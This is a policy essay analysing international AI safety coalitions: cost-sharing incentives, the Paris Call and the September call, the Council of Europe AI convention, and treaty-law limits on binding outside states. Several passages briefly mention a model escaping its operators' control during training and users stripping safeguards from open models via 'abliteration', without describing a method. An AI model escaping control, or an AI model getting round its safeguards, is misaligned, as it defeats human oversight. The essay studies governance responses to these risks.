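States are very unequal in AI. Suppose each state receives a benefit of 30 when all ten act, and one state supplies half of it. The other nine supply the remaining 15, or about 1.67 each. Acting still costs 10, and there is no members-only benefit.

If the large state stays out and six of the other nine act, each of the six only breaks even. At least seven must act before those that act gain anything. Even if all nine act, each gains only 5, while the large state receives 15 without acting.

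With these numbers, the large state should act alone, because it would give up 10 to gain 15. If it refuses, it probably expects to give up more, for example because it fears losing a technological race. If it had to give up 20, acting would leave it 5 worse off, whatever the others did. But its participation would be worth 15 to each of the nine, or 135 in all, so they could cover its loss many times over and still gain. The large state could make the same calculation and ask for much more than 5.

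Governments without leading AI developers are roughly in the position of the nine. They could test every model their own companies build and still be exposed to models from the United States and China. Their costs would often be well below 10 because they would have few models to test. Many governments could therefore sign an agreement without changing much, so the number of signatories would be a poor measure of its success.

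These governments can make it easier to act without the large state by sharing costs. If a joint testing institute replaced nine national ones and halved the cost to 5, four states would be enough instead of seven. The governments would still have to persuade foreign developers to let the institute test their models.

### What an AI coalition could keep for its members

Many AI safety measures produce both club goods and public goods, in different proportions.

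| Measure | What members can keep | What reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluations | Detailed results, and one set of tests that every member accepts | Safer models, if developers fix the faults for all customers |
| Incident alerts | Early warning and technical details | Repairs to models used worldwide |
| Joint safety research | Priority use of computing and unpublished work | Published methods |
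| Limits on training | Very little | A lower risk of catastrophe |

Shared evaluations are the closest AI equivalent of the unitary patent. If every member accepts the same tests, a developer can test a model once and sell it throughout the group. A government outside the group could not promise its developers the same saving. Members could credibly refuse this benefit to a state that had not accepted the rules, because withholding it would not endanger anyone.

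Alerts are harder to use as a reward for joining. Suppose a tester finds a way around a model's safeguards that also works on a model from a country outside the group. Members could keep the alert to themselves, but criminals might then use the foreign model against members' own citizens, so a sensible coalition would warn the foreign developer. Outsiders would know this and have less reason to join for the alerts. The group could still give members the full technical file while sending outsiders only what they need to fix the fault.

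A lower risk of catastrophe cannot be limited to members. If a training limit prevents a model from helping someone release an engineered virus, people in every country are safer. A developer that accepts the limit may also lose its lead to one that does not, and no amount of access to evaluations and alerts is likely to make up for that. Such club goods might support testing and reporting rules, but probably not a cap on training.

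Joint evaluations may appeal least to the United States, the government whose participation matters most. It already has voluntary arrangements for seeing leading models before release, so it would learn less from joint evaluations than a country with no such access. A coalition could make its markets or chips available only to those who accept its rules, but that would be pressure as well as a reward.

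### What should replace "nine"

The EU's minimum of nine states protects small countries from being ignored. Philippart notes that even a coalition of the largest member states, such as the recent "E6" initiative of six countries with more than 70% of the EU's population and economic output, must win over at least three smaller ones. But the minimum doesn't take the size of states into account, and the nine smallest have only about 20 million of the Union's 450 million people. This matters less in the EU because the authorising vote normally requires the support of states with 65% of the population.

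A minimum number of ratifications can also help a group get past the size at which members would do better to leave. In the earlier example of ten equal states, if each member gains 2 from every other member, as it might from exchanging test results, a state in a group of four would do better to leave, but in a group of five nobody wants to leave and everyone outside wants to join. If the agreement takes effect only once five states have ratified it, none of them has to be a member while the group is too small to be worth joining.

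Under Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, the treaty could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36%, rejected the protocol in 2001. The others could then reach 55% only with Russia, which accounted for about 17%. Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. The emissions threshold prevented a group of minor emitters from starting the treaty alone, but it also gave Russia a strong bargaining position.

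Reaching the threshold did not make the protocol effective. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considered the protocol's emission limits too generous and argued that tighter limits would not help unless a new arrangement enforced both participation and compliance.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states with nuclear technology, all of which must ratify it before it takes effect. More than 170 states have ratified it, but the United States, China and India are among the named states that have not, so it is not in force. The signatories already run its monitoring network without waiting for the ban to take effect, and the network has detected North Korean nuclear tests.

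An AI coalition could count states, computing or developers:

- Counting states is simple and gives small countries a role, but a group could meet the number without covering a single frontier developer.
- A share of the world's AI computing would be a better measure of influence. If the threshold were 60%, however, any state with more than 40% could block the agreement. The parties would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts for the country that hosts it or the one that regulates its owner.
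- Naming developers would cover the companies that matter now, but the list would soon be out of date and each company on it would have a veto. A rule that covered any developer above a certain amount of training computing would keep up better with new entrants.

The right threshold for participation depends on the rule. Two states are enough to start exchanging incident reports. Five or so might be enough to make a common institute for joint testing worth its cost. A cap on training should wait until the developers it would cover control most frontier computing. That threshold would probably let the United States block the cap, but a cap that left out American developers would achieve little anyway.

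A coalition should be able to adopt one AI rule before its members agree on the others. For climate policy, Barrett recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead of a single treaty. An AI coalition could likewise make separate but linked agreements on reporting, testing and training, so that a veto of the training cap would not also delay the exchange of test results.

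## AI agreements among some states, compared with the EU procedure

Several groups of states have made AI agreements without waiting for the rest. One of these, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, is a treaty, while the others are declarations and working arrangements that a government can join without changing its laws. Two declarations from autumn 2026 deal directly with frontier models: the September call by leaders of 20 countries, and the Paris Call of 9 November, which some leading developers signed alongside governments.

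### From the September call to the Paris Call

Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, trace the September call to personal contacts between leaders. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes to join. Carney could probably answer so fast because joining did not oblige Canada to do anything.

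In their call, the leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, but as part of safety protocols that companies should develop themselves, and they named no law or authority that would make it mandatory. News reports made the call sound stricter. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) said the leaders urged binding safety measures. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but described the situation as urgent enough to need practical solutions.

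*Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, noted that France was the most visible absentee at the launch. India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had not signed either, though the article cautioned that not signing did not necessarily mean opposition. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps counting Finland twice because its president and prime minister had both signed.

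Seven weeks after the launch, French President Emmanuel Macron held his own meeting with about 50 participants. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that they included US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration.

Six governments certainly signed the Paris declaration, but it is unclear whether three others did. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These three could have signed late, since the Canadian notice describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. But the Dutch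 list omits Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list, so it is not simply an updated version. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Britain's prime minister joined the meeting but does not mention a signature.

The published texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word from the same sentence. This probably matters little, since the commitments that follow include no verification procedure.

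Of the six definite signatories, all except France had also signed the September call. The other 15 countries that signed it, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, appear on neither list for Paris. Some may not have been invited, so their absence does not prove that they disliked the text. In Paris, companies joined a much smaller group of governments than the one behind the September call.

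### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The declaration covers evaluation, accountability and alerts. Most of its commitments come with a phrase that limits them.

| Subject | Commitment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Developers support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
| Test results | Signatories publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only findings that are not sensitive |
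| Safety standards | Signatories ensure strict compliance | Only with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Shutdown | Developers can stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

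The wording on independent testing is the weakest point. It lets a developer that allows no outside testing argue that such testing is not yet appropriate, and it requires no change from one that already lets a government institute test its models. The governments had asked for mandatory testing in September, but this demand became weaker once the companies to be tested also had to sign, just as a veto weakens an agreement among states.

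Unlike the September call, the Paris Call covers shutdown. Developers promise a means of stopping a model while they are still training it or using it internally. This matters because a model could escape its operators' control or attack other systems before any customer has used it. The promise does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. Signatories acknowledge the danger that users will remove a downloaded model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which suppresses its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they do not commit to any particular remedy. The sentence acknowledging this danger also defends the benefits of open models, perhaps because several of the companies release or host such models.

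Because safety standards are left to national authorities, the same promise of strict compliance requires more of companies in some countries than in others. Companies in the EU already have to comply with the AI Act, but in a country without frontier AI standards the promise requires nothing until the government sets or recognises some. The governments also recognise a need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Such laws could help victims in countries without AI developers, but the signatories have set no date for drafting them.

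The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak, according to Stanciuc, who also points out that it has no shared risk limits. The text supports this criticism, since it sets no deadline, specifies no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and assigns nobody to judge whether signatories have complied. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

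Supporters of the declaration could reply that it is only a starting point. Its signatories describe it as the beginning of a "structured framework for cooperation", and companies may promise in public what they would fight in a law. Some of the promises are also easy to check without an inspector. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the public repository of test results exists and whether a developer has described its shutdown mechanism. The reply is fair for those two commitments, but it does not hold for independent testing, because an outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise to do what it thought appropriate.

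### A binding treaty with gaps where frontier AI is developed

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence together with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and states could sign it from that September. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. A state must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its obligations.

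The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in the first year. States accept a declaration as soon as they sign it, whereas a treaty usually needs approval from national parliaments.

Parties to the convention must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply these duties or take "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore ratify the convention without imposing these duties on a frontier developer that sells to the public.

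Three exemptions narrow the convention further:

- National defence is outside its scope.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

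The research exemption matters most for frontier AI because limits on training, pre-release tests and rules for models used only inside a company all concern the period before a product reaches the public. The legally binding convention mostly does not cover that period. The developers' shutdown promise in the Paris Call expressly covers it, but has no legal force.

The convention's drafters were concerned with matters such as discrimination by automated decisions and people's right to challenge such decisions. They did not intend it as a frontier AI treaty, and it has no computing threshold or special rules for the most capable models. A coalition could add such rules in a protocol, a supplementary treaty that only willing parties would ratify. But parties that had joined the convention because it required little of companies might not ratify it.

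The Council of Europe's AI convention has stricter rules on joining than the EU procedure. Council of Europe members, the EU and other states that helped draft the convention can all sign. Once it is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite others, but only if every party consents. A single party could therefore keep out India or China indefinitely, whereas a participant in an enhanced cooperation normally cannot block a newcomer.

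Parties report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but no court rules on whether a party has complied. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave with roughly three months' notice.

### Arrangements that include the United States

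Two older arrangements have something the 2026 declarations lack, which is American participation. Neither imposes an obligation on Washington.

The first began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The new name describes the work fairly well, since members compare methods and run joint tests to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model.

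Comparable methods are useful because an institute in Kenya cannot rely on a British test result without knowing how the British testers obtained it. The Paris signatories gave the network a role in making results comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. But the network has no right to access anyone's models. The testers in its first joint exercise chose a version of Meta's Llama, whose files were already public. To test an unreleased model, an institute needs the developer's permission or a national law that requires access.

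The G7's Hiroshima process is aimed at companies. In October 2023 the seven governments agreed on 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Organisations that follow the code are expected to test models internally and externally, monitor incidents after release and publish their systems' capabilities and limitations. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that collects data and advises on policy, has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. About 20 organisations, including Google, reported in the first round. The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. Dozens of countries outside the G7 support the process through a "Friends Group", although they did not write the code.

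Much of the Paris Call was already in the Hiroshima code three years earlier. The Paris signatories cite the Hiroshima process as groundwork, along with the commitments companies made at Seoul in 2024. The clearest addition is shutdown during training and internal use. Progress on outside testing since 2023 is hard to find, since the code already encouraged it and the companies in Paris agreed to support it where appropriate.

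### The agreements side by side

A dash means that the agreement has no such rule or body.

| | EU procedure | Council of Europe convention | September call | Paris Call | Institutes' network | Hiroshima process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Council vote of all 27 states | – | – | – | – | – |
| Minimum number | Nine states | Five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members | – | – | – | – |
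| Binding force | EU law for participants | Treaty law for parties, once in force | – | – | – | – |
| Openness | Any member state that meets the conditions | Members and drafting states; others by unanimous invitation | Leaders of other countries | New endorsements | No right to join | Friends Group; any developer may report |
| Common institutions | All the EU's institutions | Conference of the Parties | – | – | Meetings and joint tests | The OECD publishes reports |
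| Court | Court of Justice | – | – | – | – | – |
| Outsiders' rights | To attend and speak in the Council, and to have their rights respected | – | – | – | – | – |

Unlike an EU group, the Paris signatories don't rely on anyone else's institutions, so the dashes in the top row are not a defect. The convention is a partial exception because the Committee of Ministers had to adopt the text before anyone could sign it. All 46 members sit on the committee, including any that will never ratify the convention. But the same states could have signed an identical treaty elsewhere without the committee's approval.

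A treaty with a minimum number of ratifications needs an official to record each one and its date, because the count determines when the treaty takes effect. The Paris Call has no such minimum and nothing depends on how many have signed, so two governments could publish different lists of signatories without anyone having to correct them. This matters little for a statement of intent, but signatories exchanging confidential test results would have to know exactly who was entitled to receive them.

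The Paris signatories have neither binding rules nor a court, and the two gaps are related. If they let a court hear complaints, its judges would have to decide whether outside testing of a particular model was "appropriate" without a definition of the term, and they could not order access even if it was. Most developers would win. A court is useful only once it has precise duties to apply, so a coalition that wants enforcement has to write those duties first. Some of the convention's duties, by contrast, are precise enough for a court, but its parties did not create one.

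Most of the AI agreements don't need to give outsiders rights because they take nothing from outsiders. A Brazilian company can sell its model in Canada on the same terms whether or not Brazil endorses the Paris Call. If the signatories made outside testing a condition of access to their markets, Brazil would have good reason to want a hearing before the rule was made, and the lack of outsider rights, shown by the dash in the bottom row, would matter.

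The table also shows where the United States has been willing to take part. It belongs to the network and the G7, for which the table lists no binding force or court, and it has signed but not ratified the one treaty. Six cases chosen for comparison cannot prove a rule, but they give little reason to expect wider membership and stronger obligations to occur together.

### Proposals from middle powers

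The governments behind the two declarations are mostly middle powers, meaning states with some economic and diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer. Zeff and colleagues describe Norway, Canada, Finland and France as an emerging alliance on AI controls. Their leaders see the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology driving its stock market and economic growth.

Carney has proposed a worldwide "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. The G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, set up the board in 2009 after the financial crisis. The board cannot make law. National regulators agree on standards there, apply them at home and review one another's progress. This worked fairly well for banks because nearly every member already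 had a regulator with legal power over its banks. Few governments have a comparable regulator for frontier developers, so a technology body modelled on the board might produce standards that its members could not apply.

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may offer a way to start such a body. According to 10 Downing Street, AI will be at the top of the agenda and Britain will try to advance work on international AI standards. The G20 would bring in the two governments missing from Paris, but it works by consensus, so either of them could block the result.

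Middle powers could instead build frontier AI themselves. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) presents a blueprint by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for mid-sized economies to pool computing, data and talent. According to the blueprint, countries that can neither develop leading models nor obtain the hardware to train them will have to choose between dependence and weakness. With a leading model of their own, these countries would have engineers who knew how such models behave, and the largest developers would find the countries harder to ignore.

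The blueprint is mainly about sovereignty, however, which can conflict with restraint. Governments that had spent billions on catching up would be reluctant to accept a limit on training just as their project approached the frontier. The project would also add another competitor to a race that some of the same governments want to slow. A joint laboratory could reduce the conflict by accepting independent tests from the start, before its sponsors had a lead to protect.

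A few middle powers could also form a rule-making coalition by adopting a short treaty while the leading developers' home states are still uninterested, then letting any state that accepts the terms join later. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which signed both declarations, would be obvious founders. The EU procedure requires nine states, but the Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force.

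States that started early would have rules ready when a larger state changed its mind. Governments often become interested in regulation after an accident, when they have little time to negotiate. They could then join a treaty that already had a secretariat, a reporting form and a few years of practice. Founding states without large developers would also face less domestic lobbying against the rules.

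But that last advantage creates a problem. Rules written without any large developer might reflect a poor understanding of how such companies work, or might place no burden on the founders. The United States would be unlikely to accept without changes a text that five small and medium-sized states had written for American companies. It would probably ask to renegotiate, and the founders would then have to choose between their rules and the member they most wanted. If the early treaty covered only procedures, such as the format of an incident report, there would be less to renegotiate.

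### The missing developers

The obvious objection to such a coalition is that it leaves out the states whose developers matter most. A Norwegian testing law, however good, would not reach a model that an American company trains in Texas and uses only internally. Nichols questions how effective the Paris commitments can be without the two countries leading the AI race. Støre is aware of the difficulty, and told Zeff and colleagues that he hears the American president saying that only beating China matters.

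One reply is that a coalition can recruit companies whose governments stay out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris text although the US government did not, which is good evidence for this. Enhanced cooperation has no equivalent, since only EU member states can take part. But the Paris text leaves outside testing largely to the companies' own judgement, and no Chinese developer is on either list. The US government could also still forbid American companies to give foreign testers access.

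Another reply is that members gain something even if no leading developer's home state ever joins. They can test models already on sale in their countries or free to download, warn one another about incidents, and train officials to understand the technology. These measures reduce the harm from released models but do nothing about the dangers that arise earlier, during training and internal use, which were the reason for including shutdown in the Paris Call.

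Supporters can also argue that states outside an agreement may join later. Hungary joined the EU prosecutor's office soon after a change of government, and an American election could have a similar effect. The comparison is optimistic, though, because Hungary was joining an EU body with a budget, a court and 24 other members, and it had no company that dominated the office's field of work.

The objection is therefore strongest against rules on training and internal use, and weakest against rules on incidents and released models. Rules on testing before release fall in between, because they depend on access that a developer can grant even if its government does not join. The wording on outside evaluation is therefore the obvious place for the Paris signatories to start. They could replace "where appropriate" with a trigger that does not depend on the developer's judgement, such as training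 a model with more than a set amount of computing power. They could then ask the companies that have already signed to accept this change, and use the answers to judge how seriously to take the November signatures.

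## Whether a coalition can legally bind states outside it

If five small states wrote a frontier AI treaty together, the United States would have no legal duty to follow it. EU law applies the same principle to states outside an enhanced cooperation, but it also gives them one duty towards the group that an AI coalition could not easily impose on outsiders.

### What outsiders owe an EU group

Under Article 20(4) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, acts adopted through enhanced cooperation "shall bind only participating Member States". A Swedish court, for example, does not have to apply the divorce rules that 17 other states share.

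Article 327 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* requires participants to respect the competences, rights and obligations of the states outside, and requires those states not to impede the participants in carrying out their plan. Spain can therefore keep the unitary patent out of its own territory, but it probably could not fine Spanish companies for obtaining one in Germany. The article does not define "impede". Hungary held up the Ukraine loan for two months by refusing to amend the EU budget, but this would be hard to call a breach, because the treaties gave Hungary that veto.

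The duty in Article 327 binds states outside a group only because they agreed to it beforehand. Every member state accepted it by ratifying the EU treaties, before anyone knew which groups would form or which states would stay out. In return, each state got a vote on authorising most groups, a seat at their meetings, a right to join later and a court to hear complaints.

States have given no comparable consent on AI. If the Paris signatories capped training runs, China could invite their developers to train in China instead without breaking any promise. A coalition could still obtain consent in advance from its own members by starting with a broad treaty that many states find easy to accept, in which they promise not to obstruct any stricter protocol that some of them adopt later. A party that stayed out of a later training cap would then be bound not to obstruct it. But this would help little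 unless the United States or China joined the first treaty.

### How far a group may affect outsiders

In 2013, the Court of Justice considered the participants' duty to respect outsiders in a dispute over the unitary patent's languages. Spain argued that the plan violated its right to join later because the Council favoured language rules that Spain could not accept. The Court disagreed, holding that participants may adopt rules an outsider would have rejected, but not measures that prevent an outsider from exercising its powers and rights or meeting its obligations.

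The patent passed this test. Spain could still grant patents under its own law, and Spanish companies could apply for the unitary patent on the same terms as German ones. Spain and Italy also complained that uniform protection would draw innovative businesses into the participating states. The Court replied that a group's law naturally applies only in the group's territory, and that this alone does not damage the internal market. On that reasoning, a group can offer businesses something that neighbouring states lack without wronging those states.

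The financial transaction tax came closer to the limit, because it would have taken money from firms in states that had rejected it. Two of its rules had this effect:

- Under the counterparty principle, a bank outside the 11 participating states counted as established in one of them if it traded with someone established there.
- Under the issuance principle, a trade was taxable if the share or bond came from a participating state, wherever the buyer and seller were.

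*The Financial Transaction Tax Proposal Under the Enhanced Cooperation Procedure* (Englisch, Vella and Yevgenyeva, 2013) gives examples of how widely the proposed tax would apply. A US bank trading options on an American company's shares in New York would owe the tax if the other party was the US branch of a German bank. The tax would also apply when a British pension fund bought German bonds from a US bank.

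In April 2013 Britain asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorising decision. It argued that the tax would violate Article 327 by applying to people, firms and transactions in non-participating states. It also argued that customary international law lets a state regulate matters abroad only if it has a close enough connection with them. Finally, it objected that non-participants would bear some of the tax's costs, although Article 332 makes participants pay for their own cooperation. Two EU directives oblige national tax authorities to help one another collect taxes and exchange information, so British officials would have had to do this work for a tax that Britain had rejected, and Britain could not have claimed the cost back.

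The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2014) records that Britain conceded in its application that the case might be premature. Britain sued anyway to preserve its right to challenge the financial transaction tax later, according to WiredGov's *CJEU rules on UK appeal against draft plans for FTT* (2014). The Council and most of its supporters answered that the disputed rules were hypothetical parts of a law that did not yet exist. Germany wanted the Court to declare the case inadmissible, arguing that Britain's arguments were unrelated to the decision it was challenging.

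The Court found the case admissible but dismissed it on 30 April 2014. It checked only whether the Council was entitled to permit the enhanced cooperation and left the content of the law for a later case, as it had with the patent's language rules.

The authorising decision enacted neither of the rules Britain feared. The counterparty principle came from the Commission's 2011 proposal, which the decision mentioned only in its preamble. The issuance principle first appeared in the Commission's new draft, about three weeks after the decision. The decision did not deal with costs either, and nobody could assess Britain's administrative costs until the participants had decided whom to tax. The Court therefore left open whether Article 332 covers such costs.

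Britain might have had more success challenging an adopted tax. The Council's own legal service found that the plan exceeded the states' taxing powers under customary law and infringed the taxing powers of non-participating states, according to the BBC's *EU financial transaction tax illegal, say lawyers*. The opinion was not binding, and International Tax Review pointed out that it covered only the counterparty principle.

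EU Law Analysis (2014), a legal blog, said a second British case would have a much greater chance of success than the first. It compared the plan to Britain taxing all the cheese bought in France. Englisch and colleagues also doubted that the two principles were lawful, but they were less sure of the outcome because they found judicial review of enhanced cooperation weak. For example, the Court looks only for manifest errors when a claim rests on customary law. The participants never adopted the tax, so the Court never had to decide how far the tax could reach.

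Under the 2014 ruling, an outsider cannot use Article 327 to stop a harmful plan early and must wait to challenge the finished law. However, EU Law Analysis suggested that the lawsuit itself may have made it harder for the participants to agree, by showing that Britain would defend its position. States outside an AI coalition would probably have no common court to turn to, even after the coalition adopted its rules.

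### Consent under general treaty law

The general rules on agreements between states are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The convention's basic rule on states outside an agreement still applies to the United States, because it restates customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the convention.

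Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. If the parties intend to give a non-party a right, the law presumes under Article 36 that it agrees, unless it indicates otherwise or the treaty requires something more.

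A state outside a treaty can therefore gain a right under it by staying silent, but it takes on an obligation only if it agrees in writing. If a coalition's treaty gives every country a right to warnings about serious AI incidents, Brazil is entitled to them even if it never replies. It does not have to send warnings itself unless it agrees to that in writing.

A state can use Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to accept one duty under a treaty without joining it. The United States might refuse a treaty on mandatory testing but agree in an exchange of letters to report incidents. Under Article 37, changing or ending that duty would then require the consent of both the United States and the treaty's parties, unless they had agreed otherwise. This might deter the United States, so the letters would need an exit clause.

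The parties to a treaty may be unable to withdraw a right they gave to a non-party if they meant it to be permanent. If coalition members want to keep detailed test results as a reward for joining, their treaty should therefore say that they can end any access they give to non-parties.

### Rules that become custom

Article 38 leaves open a slower route, in which a treaty rule comes to bind non-parties by becoming customary international law. This happens when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. On the usual view, a state can escape a new customary rule by objecting to it persistently while it is forming.

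In 1969 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, set a demanding test for when a treaty rule becomes custom and so binds states outside the treaty. West Germany had signed but not ratified a 1958 treaty on dividing the continental shelf, and Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to hold it to one of the treaty's rules. The ICJ found that the rule had not met this test. A rule could become custom in a short time, but only if state practice was extensive and almost uniform, including among the states whose interests were specially affected.

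For frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China. Sixty other governments could require tests before release for years without creating a customary rule that bound either of them. Voluntary testing in the United States would do little to establish one, because a government that arranges tests by choice is not showing that it feels legally bound to. The American order of June 2026, which rejects mandatory licensing, is closer to evidence of an objection.

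### The Security Council and its veto

The UN Security Council can create obligations for nearly every state at once because, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Like Article 327 in the EU, this power rests on advance consent. That consent covers the Council's decisions and would not extend to rules made by an AI coalition.

The Council used this power unusually broadly in April 2004. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security. That finding allowed the Council to act under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers binding measures. It required all states to do three things:

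- They must not support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain or use these weapons.
- They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them, or to help others do so.
- They must control the weapons and related materials at home, with physical security, border checks and export controls.

*Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) describes Resolution 1540 as only the second time the UN Security Council had made general law. The first was its resolution on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council had otherwise used its Chapter VII powers to respond to particular situations or conduct. The paper adds that Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor widely enough to include ordinary companies that act without the necessary government permission. A similar resolution on AI could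 therefore oblige every government to control its developers.

Resolution 1540 may already apply to a few uses of AI. It requires governments to forbid companies from helping terrorist groups develop biological weapons, and a company could give that help by knowingly supplying a model for the purpose. But it does not create a duty to test every general-purpose model that a terrorist might misuse.

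Several governments disliked the Council's method. India objected that 15 states were taking on powers to legislate for all the others, and asked who would monitor the monitors. Some would have preferred a treaty negotiated among the wider membership, although that could have taken years and the resolution took only months. Pakistan feared that the reference to Chapter VII might be used to justify force. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. In practice the Council relies on a committee to monitor what states have done. The committee was set up for two years at most, but the Council has since extended its mandate to November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

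The veto is a bigger obstacle for AI than any of these objections. A resolution of this kind needs nine votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block it, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, can therefore prevent the Council from imposing any AI rule on them. Resolution 1540 avoided this problem because the United States helped to write it. American and British officials discussed the early drafts, then agreed on a text with the other three permanent members before presenting it to the rest of the Council.

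An AI resolution would probably also have to start with an agreement between the United States and China. The Council could then extend their rule to countries where developers might otherwise move to escape it. The resolution would most likely be about keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists, a subject on which the United States has announced a protocol with China.

### Three test cases

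A coalition that cannot bind an outside state may still be able to regulate that state's companies. Treaties seldom bind companies directly, so each member would have to apply the coalition's rules through its own law.

International law limits how far such a law may reach. Englisch and colleagues separate the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may make rules for conduct on its territory, for its own nationals wherever they are, and for conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, substantial harmful effects at home. But it may not enforce these rules on another state's territory unless international law permits it.

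Suppose a coalition bans any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power until independent testers approve it, and an outside state has not accepted the ban.

| Case | Legal claim on the outside state | Legal claim on the company |
|---|---|---|
| The state trains a banned model at home | None under the treaty | Normally none |
| Its company sells the model inside the coalition | None | Yes, over the sale |
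| Its company trains on computers inside the coalition | None | Yes, over the training |

In the first case, Article 34 rules out any claim that the state has broken the ban. The coalition could instead invoke an older rule of customary law, under which a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries. States developed this rule mainly for problems such as pollution, and it is unclear whether it covers AI training. It also requires harm or a serious risk of harm, whereas the ban would apply even to a model that turned out to be safe. The coalition would therefore have a better claim after an accident, or with evidence that the model was escaping control, than when training began.

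A private contractor that trained the model for the state would be almost as hard to reach. Members could argue that the model threatened harm on their territory, but they would struggle to prove this before anyone had used it, and they could not send inspectors. They could forbid their own citizens and companies to work on the project, because nationality is a sufficient link for jurisdiction.

A company based outside the coalition acts on the coalition's territory when it sells to customers there, so members can demand a test before the sale, fine the company or order it to withdraw the model. The EU's AI Act already applies to developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The company's home state has no duty to make it comply or to help collect a fine.

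The company might object that the coalition was really regulating how the company trained its model in Texas. In 2011, the Court of Justice rejected a similar objection from American airlines to an EU law that charged them for emissions from entire flights to and from Europe. The Court upheld the law because the flights landed at or left from EU airports. A rule about training would have a comparable link with the coalition if it applied only to models sold there. The link would be much weaker if an American developer sold a Norwegian bank's New York office access to a model for use in New York. Norway could regulate its own bank, but a penalty on the developer would resemble the counterparty principle in the transaction tax.

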